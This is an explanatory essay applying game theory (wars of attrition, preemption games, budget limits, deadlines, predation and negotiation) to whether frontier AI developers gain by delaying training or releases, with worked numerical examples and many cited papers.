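# Strategic delay and deadlines in competition between AI developers

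## What is strategic delay in competition between AI developers?

Strategic delay means acting later than one could because one expects the delay to change what a rival does or what one gains against that rival. In artificial intelligence, the rivals are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they may delay training a new model or releasing it. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, holding back wins some contests and loses others. People usually describe competition between AI developers as a race, which suggests that going as fast as possible is always best.

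Two developers, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100. A could start training its next model today but is considering waiting. Whether waiting is wise depends largely on what A is waiting for.

### What A might wait for

A might hope that B will leave. Suppose staying in the contest costs each developer 5 a month in salaries, electricity and interest, and B has trouble raising money. If B gives up after four months, A has spent 20 but takes the prize and comes out 80 ahead, entirely because B left.

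A might also delay because it expects cheaper or better tools. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and training costs 40 today but will cost 25 in six months, when better chips arrive. If training now wins the prize for certain, A nets 60. If A waits, it nets 75, provided that B has not taken the prize in the meantime. If the chance that B has taken it is q, waiting is worth 75 × (1 − q), which is more than 60 only if q is below 20%. The better chips would arrive with or without B, so B affects A's decision only because it might take the prize first.

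A third reason to wait is to give safety research time to advance. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), while a safety threshold rises at a steady pace, slower than a racing firm. The threshold represents factors such as the state of alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, whichever firm caused it. Slowing down so that safety work can keep up is called pacing. If an AI model trained today carried a 30% chance of disaster and a year of safety work cut that to 10%, waiting a year would raise A's expected prize from 70 to 90. But the risk in the paper's model depends only on the firm in front, so if B is level with A and keeps racing, A's wait removes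 none of the danger and A may also lose the prize.

Finally, A may hold back in the hope that B will do the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies similarly complained in the open statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This kind of delay achieves little unless B notices it and holds back too.

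### Holding back a release, a training run or everything

A also has to decide what to delay. A release delay keeps a finished model from the public, though development may continue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were in place. Amodei said that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, from a post defending the company against a critic, but it is plausible that the delay reduced the lead, because for four months rivals could sell their products without competing against a publicly available Mythos model.

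A's research continues at the same pace while A delays a release, and B knows this. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, each firm deploys its new capabilities after a fixed lag, and its rival cannot see them until then. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, and makes it harder for the two to keep to a slow pace. So if A delays a release out of caution, B may suspect that A is secretly building a lead.

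A development delay postpones or slows the training of a more capable model, which does set A back relative to its rival. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the initial stage of training, from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the rival keeps its speed, a six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead. A development delay can also push back the release. When OpenAI paused development of its Astra model in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that any future release could slip too. A release delay need not slow development, since a company can hold back a finished model while training the next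 one at full speed.

If A stops for good, B faces a competitor of known and fixed strength, whereas if A only pauses, B has to guess when A will resume and how fast it will then advance. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm advances until it stops and can never restart, though it keeps earning from the technology it has already built.

In public debate, people use different words for the same event. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects "stopping or pausing AI development" as "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down. He describes the postponed training run as a delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, links to the same essay and calls the postponement a pause.

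### The ideas from game theory

A *payoff* is a player's gains minus its costs, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The 60 that A nets by training immediately is a payoff, and so is 75 × (1 − q). The single prize of 100 is a simplification that makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm instead earns a stream of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, which is closer to how companies earn money.

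Now let A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to wait for the safety work or to race. If both wait, they later share the prize safely, 50 each. A lone racer takes all of it, and two racers split it. Any racing at all brings a 60% chance of a shared disaster that leaves both with nothing. (The 60% is there to make the example work and is nobody's forecast.) The payoffs are then:

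| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 40 |
| **A races** | A 40, B 0 | A 20, B 20 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player could gain by changing only their own. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory*, each player's action must be the best one given what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs must be correct. The table has two equilibria. If both developers wait, one who switched to racing would get 40 instead of 50. If both race, one who switched to waiting would get nothing instead of 20. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

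If the chance of disaster falls to 20%, a lone racer expects 80 and two racers expect 40 each. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other does, so both developers end up with 40 when they could have had 50. In this example, that happens whenever the risk of disaster is below 50%. Fudenberg and Koh find the same division in a much richer model. When risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, a firm keeps developing regardless of its rival, but when risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the rival also stops. This means developers can find it harder to escape a moderate danger than a grave one.

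*Backward induction* solves games in which players move in turn and see each other's moves. It finds the best choice at the last move, takes that choice as given, and then works back to the move before it (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*). Suppose the disaster risk is again 60%, but A chooses first and B sees that choice. If A has waited, B gets 50 by waiting and 40 by racing, so B waits. If A has raced, B gets 20 by racing and 0 by waiting, so B races. A therefore gets 50 by waiting and 20 by racing, so A waits. The outcome in which both race is no longer a solution, only because B can see what A does.

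*Subgame perfection* rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if every player's plan is the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Suppose B announces beforehand that it will race no matter what. If A believes this, A does best to race too, since it gets 20 by racing and nothing by waiting. The two plans form a Nash equilibrium because B never has to carry out its threat against an A that waits. But the equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because if A had waited, B would have lost 10 by racing. Promises fail the same test if keeping them would hurt the player who made them when they fall due.

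A *mixed strategy* is a plan that leaves the choice partly to chance. In the earlier contest, where staying costs 5 a month, if B knew that A would leave at the end of the fourth month, B would only have to stay a day longer, and A would have spent 20 for nothing. A therefore does better to keep its leaving date unpredictable. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) gives the textbook result that each player in a mixed-strategy equilibrium balances the cost of one more instant of delay against the chance that the rival gives up in that instant.

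That chance is a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If B's hazard rate of leaving is 5% a month, the chance that B is still there after a year is 0.95^12, or about 54%. Disasters have hazard rates too, and in the models by Fudenberg and Koh, that rate depends on how far the leading firm has pushed the technology.

*Discounting* expresses the fact that a prize next year is worth less than the same prize now. At a discount rate of 1% a month, 100 a year from now is worth about 89 today. Hazard works in the same direction. If there is also a 2% hazard each month that something destroys the prize, the two rates add up. In general a prize V that arrives after t months is worth

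V × e^(−(r + λ)t)

today, where r is the discount rate and λ the hazard rate. With the numbers above, 100 a year from now comes to about 70. For a year's waiting just to break even, the prize at the end of it would have to be about 143, because the later prize shrinks by the same factor (143 × 0.70 is about 100).

### Would A rather move first or second?

Economists classify games of timing by whether a player prefers to move before or after the rival. If players prefer to move after, the game is a war of attrition, in which each side gives something up by staying and the one that stays longer wins. If they prefer to move before, it is a preemption game, in which each side would gain by waiting but loses if the other moves first. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) draws this distinction and adds that in many real situations it is unclear which kind of game a market will become.

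The two kinds of game also look different to an observer. In a war of attrition, players drop out at a certain rate, so the waits are long and irregular. In a preemption game, usually nothing happens until one player suddenly moves. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2015) derives this contrast for a very general class of timing games.

The test's answer depends on which move an AI developer is considering. If the move is quitting the contest, A wants to go second, because whoever is left takes the 100. If the move is launching a new kind of model, A probably wants to go first. If the move is slowing down for safety, A again wants to go second. Fudenberg and Koh show how this last preference arises when news of a rival's stop arrives late, because each firm waits for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The same two companies can face all three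 situations in the same month. The answer for a given move can also change. Stańczak and Struski cite work by Hoppe from 2000 in which uncertainty about a new technology turns a preemption game into a waiting game. The less likely the technology is to be profitable, the more attractive it becomes to let another firm try it first.

If A decides it is in a war of attrition and sets out to outlast B, something on B's side has to run out. It could be time, if B faces a fixed deadline. It could also be a fighting fund, a finite stock such as cash that pays for staying in the contest, so that B must leave once it is spent. Stańczak and Struski add another kind of stock, which earns money during the wait and shrinks as it does so, like a shop's old inventory still on sale at the old price. One of their examples is "an unused AI compute allocation".

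That example fits a developer who has reserved a fixed number of hours on somebody else's chips and cannot get more, but not one who owns a data centre. Chips age and newer ones overtake them, but if A waits a month, B's chips still work at the end of it, and B has had a month of training out of them. Delay beats an opponent whose resources run down, and a month of waiting hardly reduces computing power, the main resource in this contest. If A is to gain by outlasting B, the waiting has to wear down something other than B's computing power, and do so faster than it weakens A's own position.

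## When does it pay to outlast a rival?

Suppose that A and B are again competing for a prize worth 100, and that staying in now costs each of them 10 a month until one quits. The developer that quits gets nothing, and the other takes the prize. Each developer chooses only how long to stay.

Neither can settle on a fixed date, since the other could win by staying a day longer. A very late date does not help. If both plan to stay for six months and a coin toss decides who gets the prize, each expects 50 − 60 = −10 and would do better to quit on the first day. Maynard Smith (1974) made this argument in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, about disputes in which nobody gets hurt and the animal that displays longer wins.

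His solution was a mixed strategy that leaves each contestant indifferent between quitting now and staying a moment longer. Let c be the monthly cost, V the prize and h the rival's hazard rate of quitting. Staying for a short time dt costs c × dt and brings a chance h × dt of winning V, so the cost and the expected gain balance when

h = c/V.

With c = 10 and V = 100, each developer quits at a hazard rate of 0.1 a month, so it plans to stay 10 months on average. The contest ends when either developer quits, so the two rates add to 0.2 and the average contest lasts 5 months. Half of all contests end within three and a half months, and about one in eleven lasts more than a year. Each developer spends 50 on average and wins half the time, so its expected gain is zero.

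A cannot improve on this by choosing a particular date to quit. Suppose it plans to quit after six months if B has not quit first. The chance that B quits within that time is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%, so A wins 45 on average. A also expects to pay for four and a half months, which costs 45. The expected gain and cost cancel for any other date too. Geritz (2011) shows this in the lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* by noting that all dates must yield the same payoff and that quitting at once yields zero.

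Lower costs don't help a developer if its rival's costs fall equally. If staying in costs each developer 2 a month instead of 10, the average contest lasts 25 months instead of 5, so each still spends 50 on average. Past spending doesn't affect how much longer the contest is likely to last. At a cost of 10 a month, two developers still competing after a year can expect to continue for another five months.

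The prize, V, is only the difference between winning and losing. Maynard Smith made this point to explain a result that may seem absurd, that two rivals would on average spend the whole value of the prize between them. A bird that loses a good territory can still breed in a worse one, so V is the difference in value between the two. Similarly, if a developer that drops out could still earn 60 by selling specialised software, the prize of 100 is really worth 40. The average contest then lasts two months and costs each side 20.

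Maynard Smith also asked whether a contestant would gain by showing how long it meant to continue. If contestants could lie, they would all claim to be ready to continue indefinitely, but if they had to tell the truth, a rival would outlast anyone who announced a short stay. He cited a study of Siamese fighting fish in which eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end. By the same logic, rivals learn nothing from a chief executive's statement that the company will stay for as long as it takes.

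Rivals can lose much less by recognising some difference between them and letting it settle the contest. The difference need not affect who would win a fight. In an experiment by Kummer that Maynard Smith describes, a male baboon who had watched another male pair up with a female left the couple alone. When Kummer reversed the two males' roles with a different female, the other male held back. If whoever came first always stays and the latecomer always leaves, a contestant who is equally likely to arrive first or second has an expected payoff of 50 instead of zero.

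### The general conditions

Economists have since applied the game to strikes, price wars and failing industries. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) defines it in general terms. The player who concedes first is called the leader and the other the follower, regardless of who has the better technology. A contest is a war of attrition if, at any moment before the end, following brings a higher return than either leading or conceding at the same moment as the rival, and the return to leading falls over time.

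In the example, a developer that concedes after t months gets −10t, its rival gets 100 − 10t, and a tie gives each of them 50 − 10t, so the conditions hold. In the more general formula for the hazard rate, the rival must quit at a rate equal to the speed at which a developer's payoff from leading (conceding first) falls, divided by the gap between its payoffs from following and leading. In the example, this rate is 10/100 per month, as before.

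The random contest is only one of several equilibria. In another, B quits on the first day because A intends to stay forever. This intention costs A nothing, since B leaves before A has to act on it. A quitting at once because B intends to stay is also an equilibrium. Others mix these outcomes with the random contest. For example, B might quit on the first day with a probability of 30% and, if it stays, both developers then quit at the usual rates. A's expected gain is then 30 and B's is zero. So we can't predict from V and c alone who will win, or even whether there will be a fight, which is a serious weakness in a theory meant to tell A whether to hold on.

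### When one side wants the prize more

The problem gets worse when the developers value winning differently. Suppose winning is worth 100 to A but only 50 to B, and each still pays 10 a month. B's quitting rate has to keep A indifferent between staying in and quitting, so it is 10/100, or 10% a month. A's has to do the same for B, so it is 10/50, or 20% a month. A therefore quits at twice B's rate and wins only a third of the time, even though it values the prize twice as much.

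This looks wrong, and Levin (2004), who works through a similar example in *Wars of Attrition*, also finds it odd. The arithmetic is correct, but each player's behaviour depends only on the other player's prize and costs. If A and B valued the prize equally and A halved its costs, B would quit half as often, and A would win less often than before. I doubt that any company has ever worried that cheaper finance would make its rivals hold out longer. Levin suggests that a more realistic equilibrium might be the one in which the player who values the prize less drops out immediately.

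A small change to the model gives roughly that result. Suppose A and B each have a 1% chance of being a type that never quits, and each knows its own type but not its rival's. As the contest goes on, ordinary developers leave, so a rival that remains is more and more likely to be one that never quits. At some date, an ordinary developer would be sure that its rival will never quit, and would leave. Levin shows that this date must be the same for A and B, because an ordinary developer has no reason to stay once every ordinary rival has gone.

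At the quitting rates above, it would take 23 months for every ordinary A to have left, but 46 months for every ordinary B. The only way for B to catch up is to leave on the first day with some probability. Levin's formula for that probability is

1 − z_B × z_A^(−λ_A/λ_B),

where z is a player's chance of being the type that never quits and λ is its monthly cost divided by its prize. With the numbers here this comes to 1 − 0.01 × 10, or 90%. A's expected gain rises from zero to 90, and B's stays at zero.

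The less likely the stubborn types are, the more likely B is to leave on the first day. The probability that B does so is 68% if the chance of a stubborn type is 10%, and 99% if that chance is 0.01%. It also depends on how much the players differ. If the prize is worth 90 to B instead of 50, and the chance of a stubborn type is again 1%, B leaves on the first day only 37% of the time.

Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, explain why such a small doubt has so large an effect. In the original game, a player loses nothing by planning to stay forever if the rival is sure to leave. Once there is some chance that the rival will never leave, planning to stay longer raises the player's expected losses. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, likewise found that adding an "irrational" strategy for each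 player can single out the equilibrium in which the weaker player concedes immediately. In their model, a player can be weaker simply by being more impatient.

In practice, A does not know exactly what the prize is worth to B. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) models two players who each know only their own valuation, but who both know which of them is likely to have the higher one. He finds that the player expected to value the prize less almost always quits at the start, even if it actually values the prize more. This result holds only if the chance that a player will never quit is extremely small. If that chance is larger, the weaker-looking player exits quickly instead of instantly, and players who look nearly equal still fight.

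If Myatt is right, developers have a reason to spend money on looking determined. But Maynard Smith's point about lying still applies, so they have to spend it on something a weaker company could not easily imitate.

Economists disagree about how much attrition to expect between unequal players. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, question the usual focus on mixed strategies, using a model in which the payoffs from staying vary randomly and the players get different returns from leaving. Decamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, also study randomly varying payoffs, but construct an equilibrium in which unequal firms do engage in attrition. I put more weight on the prediction about who gives way than on any prediction about how long it takes.

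### Leaving a shrinking market

The closest business case is an industry where falling demand can no longer support every firm. *Exit* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1985) studies firms that differ in size but have the same unit costs, each of which must either keep all its capacity or close. It concludes that the largest firm leaves first.

The argument uses backward induction. Suppose A is the larger firm and would lose money after month 20 even if it had the market to itself, while B could stay profitable alone until month 35. A must leave by month 20. Just before then, B would accept a few weeks of losses in return for fifteen months alone, so A cannot outlast it and should leave earlier. The same reasoning applies to the month before, and so on back to the date when the two firms first start losing money by sharing the market. A therefore leaves on that date without trying to outlast B. A larger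 firm can avoid having to leave first if its size lowers its running costs, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggest that the cost advantage has to be surprisingly big.

*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) assumes instead that each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. Some firms may have costs so low that they would never want to leave, which gives the player who never quits a sensible motive. Each firm grows more pessimistic the longer its rival stays, because staying suggests that the rival's costs are low. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B can afford to stay forever, and that otherwise B has a 10% chance of quitting each month. If B is still there after a year, A should raise the first estimate to over a quarter, and after two years to more than half.

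Takahashi (2011) extended this model to more than two firms and applied it to American cinemas between 1949 and 1955, when television was taking their audiences. He estimated that cinemas losing money stayed open if they expected to outlast their competitors, which significantly delayed closures. The evidence on firm size is more mixed. Lieberman (1990), in *Exit from Declining Industries*, examined 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close.

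Ghemawat and Nalebuff's argument starts from a date after which A could not survive even without a rival. The market for AI models is growing, so there is no such date from which A and B can reason backwards. Growth also gives a developer that is losing money today a reason to stay that a cinema owner in 1953 lacked.

### Are AI developers in a war of attrition?

This reasoning applies only if staying longer leaves a developer worse off. A developer pays for salaries, electricity and interest while it stays, but it also earns money from its existing models. If B spends 10 a month and takes in 10, it can stay forever, and A will wait in vain. Even a developer with heavy losses may have little reason to leave. Suppose B loses 10 a month but the company's sale price rises by 12 a month. The return to conceding then rises by 2 a month, so Hendricks and colleagues' condition fails, and B's owners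 do better by waiting to sell, whatever A does.

Whether a delay helps A outlast B also depends on which of them it hurts more. In a war of attrition, A carries on as normal and delays only its own departure. A developer that holds back a finished model still pays its staff, but gives up sales that B can go on making. Say this raises A's monthly cost from 10 to 15, while B's remains at 10 and the prize is 100 for both. If each has a 1% chance of being a player who never quits, A is now the weaker party, and under Levin's formula it leaves on the first day with a probability of 78%. Delaying a release to exhaust B is therefore self-defeating unless the delay costs B more than it costs A.

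The winner also gets the full prize only if the loser leaves the market. *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) describes a model in which firms can reduce their capacity gradually. The larger firms shrink to the size of their smaller rivals, and no firm has to leave. An AI developer could similarly stop training the most capable models and keep selling cheaper ones. A would still gain something from this, but less than the full prize.

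Someone could also buy B. The buyer would get B's researchers, models and chips, and might have more money than B ever had. If there is a 50% chance that the buyer continues B's work and leaves A with nothing, B's departure is worth 50 to A instead of 100. A potential buyer makes B more willing to quit, since B has less to lose, but also makes outlasting B less useful to A.

Finally, there are more than two developers. If A, B and an equally strong C are fighting over a single prize and B leaves, the remaining contest is worth nothing on average to either A or C. A therefore has no reason to spend anything to outlast B. Betto and Thomas describe equilibria for contests with more than two players of unequal strength in which only two take part. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all been spending heavily for years, which is hard to reconcile with a war of attrition over a single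 prize. I think it is more likely that the market has room for several developers, or that staying hurts them less than their spending suggests.

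## What changes when the rival has a deadline or a limited budget?

In the random contest, A and B could each stay for as long as they were willing to pay. Now suppose B has to quit at month 15, when a large loan falls due, while A can last until month 20. Both know these dates. The prize is still worth 100, and staying still costs each 10 a month.

We can solve this by working backward. If both are still competing after month 5, A has less than ten months to wait before B has to leave. Waiting that long would cost A less than the prize is worth, so A will certainly stay. B would then gain nothing by continuing, so it would quit at month 5. On the first day, A can therefore expect to wait at most five months, at a cost of 50, so it will certainly stay from then on too. B knows this and quits immediately, and A wins the full 100 without waiting.

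A later deadline wouldn't change B's decision. Each step of the argument goes back ten months, the time it would take A to spend as much as the prize is worth. If B could last until month 60 and A a little longer, the argument would take six steps instead of two, but B would still quit on the first day.

Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, prove this for two players who take turns raising their bids by one small unit and never get their money back. The player with the larger budget wins at once, even if the prize is worth less to that player and both budgets are far larger than the prize. They acknowledge that Leininger published very similar results in 1991. In the example, A would win even if the prize were worth 20 to A and 100 to B; each step would then go back two months instead of ten. Without limits,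 a small chance that either developer would never quit was enough to favour the one that wanted the prize more, but a known limit overrides that effect.

The result that one extra day of endurance decides everything is fragile, partly because B may be able to move its limit. If the limit is a fighting fund of 150, it lasts fifteen months at 10 a month, but thirty months if B can halve its costs. A's limit at month 20 would then come first, and A would be the one to quit on the first day. B cannot move a calendar deadline, which, as Stańczak and Struski note, arrives whatever the player does.

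A larger budget also matters much less if developers can spend a lot at once. Suppose A has 200 and B has 150, but the prize is worth only 40 to A and 100 to B. If both can spend only month by month, A wins. But if B can spend 50 in a single day, A would have to spend more than the prize is worth to it to keep up. Dekel and colleagues show that the winner in this version is usually the player for whom the smaller of two numbers, its budget and the value it puts on the prize, is higher, apart from some cases in which moving first helps the other player. That number is 40 for A and 100 for B, so B wins without ever having to make the large bid. AI developers can spend in such jumps, for example by signing a contract for a data centre, so a richer rival that cares little about the prize is less of a threat than the first result implies.

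The argument also requires that both developers can change their minds as the months pass. If each had to fix its quitting date in advance, B could plan to stay for all fifteen months. Outlasting B would then cost A 150 for a prize of 100, so A's best plan would be to quit at once. In *Wars of attrition with spending constraints*, Hwang and Koh study players with limited budgets who fix their quitting times in advance, and find an equilibrium in which the players randomise.

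When both developers face the same deadline, neither quits shortly before it. Suppose a customer will choose between A and B at month 15, by tossing a coin if both are still bidding. In the last five months, staying until the decision costs less than the 50 that the coin toss is worth, so neither developer quits. Before month 10, each quits at the usual rate of 10% a month, and about one contest in seven gets that far. Someone who watched only the last five months would wrongly think that neither developer would ever quit.

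### When the rival hides how much it has

B quits on the first day because both sides know it would run out of money first. A poor developer therefore has a strong reason to hide its bank balance. In *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu (2023) model two players, each either rich or poor, who know only their own budgets. If both are rich, one must be able to last slightly longer than the other, and here that is B.

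Suppose a poor developer has a fund of 150, enough for fifteen months. A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is rich, and B thinks A is equally likely to be rich or poor. For A to be indifferent between staying and quitting, B has to quit at a rate of 10% a month, as in the contest without budgets. If B did this from the start, it would still be competing after fifteen months with a probability of e^(−1.5), or 22%. A poor B would have run out of money by then, so this would require a 22% chance that B is rich. The chance is only 10%, so a poor B must quit immediately with some probability.

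In equilibrium, a poor B quits on the first day with 61% probability and otherwise stays, pretending to be rich. If B is still there on the second day, A raises its estimate that B is rich from 10% to 22%, and the contest continues for almost five months on average. The average is about two months when contests that end on the first day are included. If both budgets were public, the contest would end immediately.

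If a poor developer's fund lasted twenty months, bluffing would be easier, and the average contest would last more than three and a half months. But if the fund lasted twenty-four months, the threshold would fall from 22% to 9%. A's 10% estimate would then be above the threshold, and A would quit on the first day even if it were rich. Giving poor developers more money can therefore make a contest longer or end it immediately. Huangfu and colleagues also consider budgets of every size. In that case, players with small budgets may quit before they have spent everything, while those above a certain cutoff stay until the money is gone.

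They list several similar cases. Trade unions build up strike funds before wage talks and make sure employers hear about them. The American electronics chains Best Buy and Circuit City competed on price for more than ten years before Circuit City went bankrupt. British Satellite Broadcasting and Sky TV fought for two years and then merged, so neither won outright.

If A is waiting for B to run out of money, a rich B and a poor B that is bluffing will look the same to it. Seeing B's accounts would tell A which one it faces. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, points out that this would end the contest only if the two sides are fighting because of what they don't know about each other. Two ride-hailing companies in a price war may know each other's finances and still not know how much capital either will be able to raise next year. In his model, both keep fighting until conditions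 turn sufficiently against one of them.

Competitors can choose the size of their budgets. Foster (2018), in *Wars of Attrition with Endogenously Determined Budget Constraints*, lets players first choose how much to invest, which then limits how long they can compete. When the players are alike, they choose the amount at random and plan to use all of it. If A raises money to outlast B, it therefore cannot assume that B's bank balance will stay the same.

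A player may stay in the contest even when everyone knows it is weaker. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (Agastya and McAfee, 2006) models a war that a player can win only by winning a series of battles. In one kind of equilibrium the two sides fight to the finish, and in the other they stop fighting and both remain.

### Can a developer make its rival run out of money?

According to the long-purse theory of predation, a rich firm can drive out a poorer one by starting a price war in which both lose money. The obvious objection is that investors will lend the poorer firm enough to survive if its business is sound, and that the rich firm, knowing this, won't attack.

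Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explain why investors might not lend to a firm. Investors cannot easily tell whether a manager is working hard or wasting their money, so they threaten to stop funding the firm if its results are poor. This threat disciplines the manager, but it also means that rivals can get rid of the firm by making its results poor.

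Suppose A can spend 30 to spoil B's results for a year, and gains 100 if B's investors then withdraw. If they always withdraw after a bad year, the attack is worthwhile. If they withdraw only a quarter of the time, A's expected gain is 25, which is less than the attack costs. But B's manager then has less to fear from any bad year, including one the manager caused. Bolton and Scharfstein find that the best contract balances these two dangers, so investors may knowingly leave a firm somewhat exposed to attack.

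Under this theory, A has no reason to delay. A can turn B's investors against B only by taking B's customers, either by cutting prices or by releasing better models sooner. Holding back a finished model would only help B pass its investors' test.

An attack may also fail to remove B. *Predatory pricing: strategic theory and legal policy* discusses the American cigarette maker Liggett, which introduced cheap unbranded cigarettes. A larger rival, Brown & Williamson, sold below cost for 18 months, until Liggett raised its prices and largely followed those of other companies. Liggett stayed in the market but competed less aggressively, which probably benefited Brown & Williamson.

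The Supreme Court ruled against Liggett in 1993. Over the next six years, plaintiffs won none of 37 reported decisions in predatory pricing cases. Defendants won 34, and the parties settled the other three. A plaintiff has to show, among other things, that the attacker was likely to earn back its losses. *Predatory pricing* argues that judges paid too little attention to newer theories, including the one about investors, under which such attacks make financial sense.

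### When the deadline makes the rival launch

So far, B's only option when its time ran out was to leave. But a developer about to run out of money might launch whatever it has. If B gets nothing for leaving and ignores the harm a launch might do to others, launching with even a 5% chance of success is better for it than leaving. A potential buyer makes such a launch less likely. If somebody would pay 40 for B, B would launch only if its chance of winning the 100 was above 40%.

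Suppose B has to launch by a certain date. Its launch wins the prize with probability q, fails harmlessly with probability f and causes a shared disaster with probability d, where q + f + d = 1. If A waits for the launch, it can take the prize only if B fails harmlessly, so waiting is worth 100f. If A moves now, it succeeds with probability s, so moving is worth 100s. A should wait only if f is greater than s.

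With q at 30%, f at 50% and d at 20%, waiting is worth 50, so A should wait if its own chance of success now is below 50%. If B's deadline is two months away, waiting also reduces A's payoff by 20, which lowers the threshold to 30%. The formula assumes A is certain to win after B fizzles, so A should be less willing to wait if a third developer might take the prize first.

In the formula, losing to B and a shared disaster are equally bad for A, because A gets nothing either way. If q were 10% and d were 40%, waiting would still be worth 50 to A, even though a disaster would be twice as likely. For everyone else, the difference between B winning and a disaster matters a great deal. So a delay that serves A's interest may mean standing by while a desperate rival does something dangerous.

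Suppose A also has an existing business worth 100, which would survive a win by B but not a disaster. With the original figures, waiting is worth 50 − 20 = 30. If A can move now with a 40% chance of success and a 5% chance of disaster, moving is worth 40 − 5 = 35. A should then move if doing so would make B call off its launch. If B would launch anyway, A might do better to remove the pressure on B, for instance by buying it or lending it money.

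A weak rival's choice also depends on how far away its deadline is. It is likely to gamble on a launch if the deadline is close and to leave if it is distant. Suppose that B cannot launch before the deadline, and that the chances are again 30%, 50% and 20%. With two months to go, B stays and launches, because waiting costs it 20 and the launch is worth 30 to it. With fifteen months to go, waiting would cost B 150, so it would stay only if it expected A to quit first. But A has more at stake in B's launch than B does (50 against 30), so A is willing to wait through the last five months and B only through the last three. Reasoning backwards again shows that B quits on the first day. If the chances of winning and fizzling were instead 50% and 20%, A would be the one to quit.

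### When a deadline helps the side that has it

In a war of attrition, B's deadline forces out only B and leaves A with the prize, whereas in a negotiation, one side's deadline ends the talks for both. If A and B are negotiating over a shared data centre and B has to settle by Friday, neither gets it unless they agree by then. If B hides the deadline, A thinks there is plenty of time and holds out for better terms while B hurries. If B reveals it, both have to hurry.

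Many guides to negotiation advise people under time pressure to keep their deadlines secret, especially if they are in a weak position. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* describes an experiment that tested this advice by varying the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators did better if they revealed their deadlines, whatever their alternatives. *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) also favours disclosure.

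In *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, Gino and Moore (2008) argue that disclosing a weakness can make a negotiator stronger. A public web page now records where the paper's data came from and has space for its authors to explain whether they decided to retract it, so readers should check the page before relying on the paper.

Theory suggests that keeping a deadline secret doesn't help much. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) modelled two bargainers who can make offers at any moment and who each know only their own deadline. In the only equilibrium, each demands everything until its own deadline arrives and then concedes everything. The bargainer with the earlier deadline therefore gets nothing, even though the other side didn't know that deadline.

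Both sides may want a deadline. Suppose A and B need a common safety test for their models, and each prefers its own because it has already built the tools. Each knows whether its own test is good but not whether the other's is. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) models disputes like this one, including one between two firms that need a common technical standard. In the model, at most one of the two proposals is good. Delay hurts both sides, and if they haven't agreed by the deadline, a coin toss decides.

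A developer with a good test holds out for it. A developer with a poor test has to weigh the private benefit of using its own test against the chance that the other test is better. Suppose a good test is worth 10 more to each developer than a poor one, and a developer gains an extra 4 from using its own test. A developer with a poor test then prefers its own only if it thinks the chance that the other test is also poor is above 60%. That estimate falls the longer the other side holds out, so developers with poor tests gradually give in. The delay causes large losses, but it reveals information about the quality of the tests that neither side could have proved by talking.

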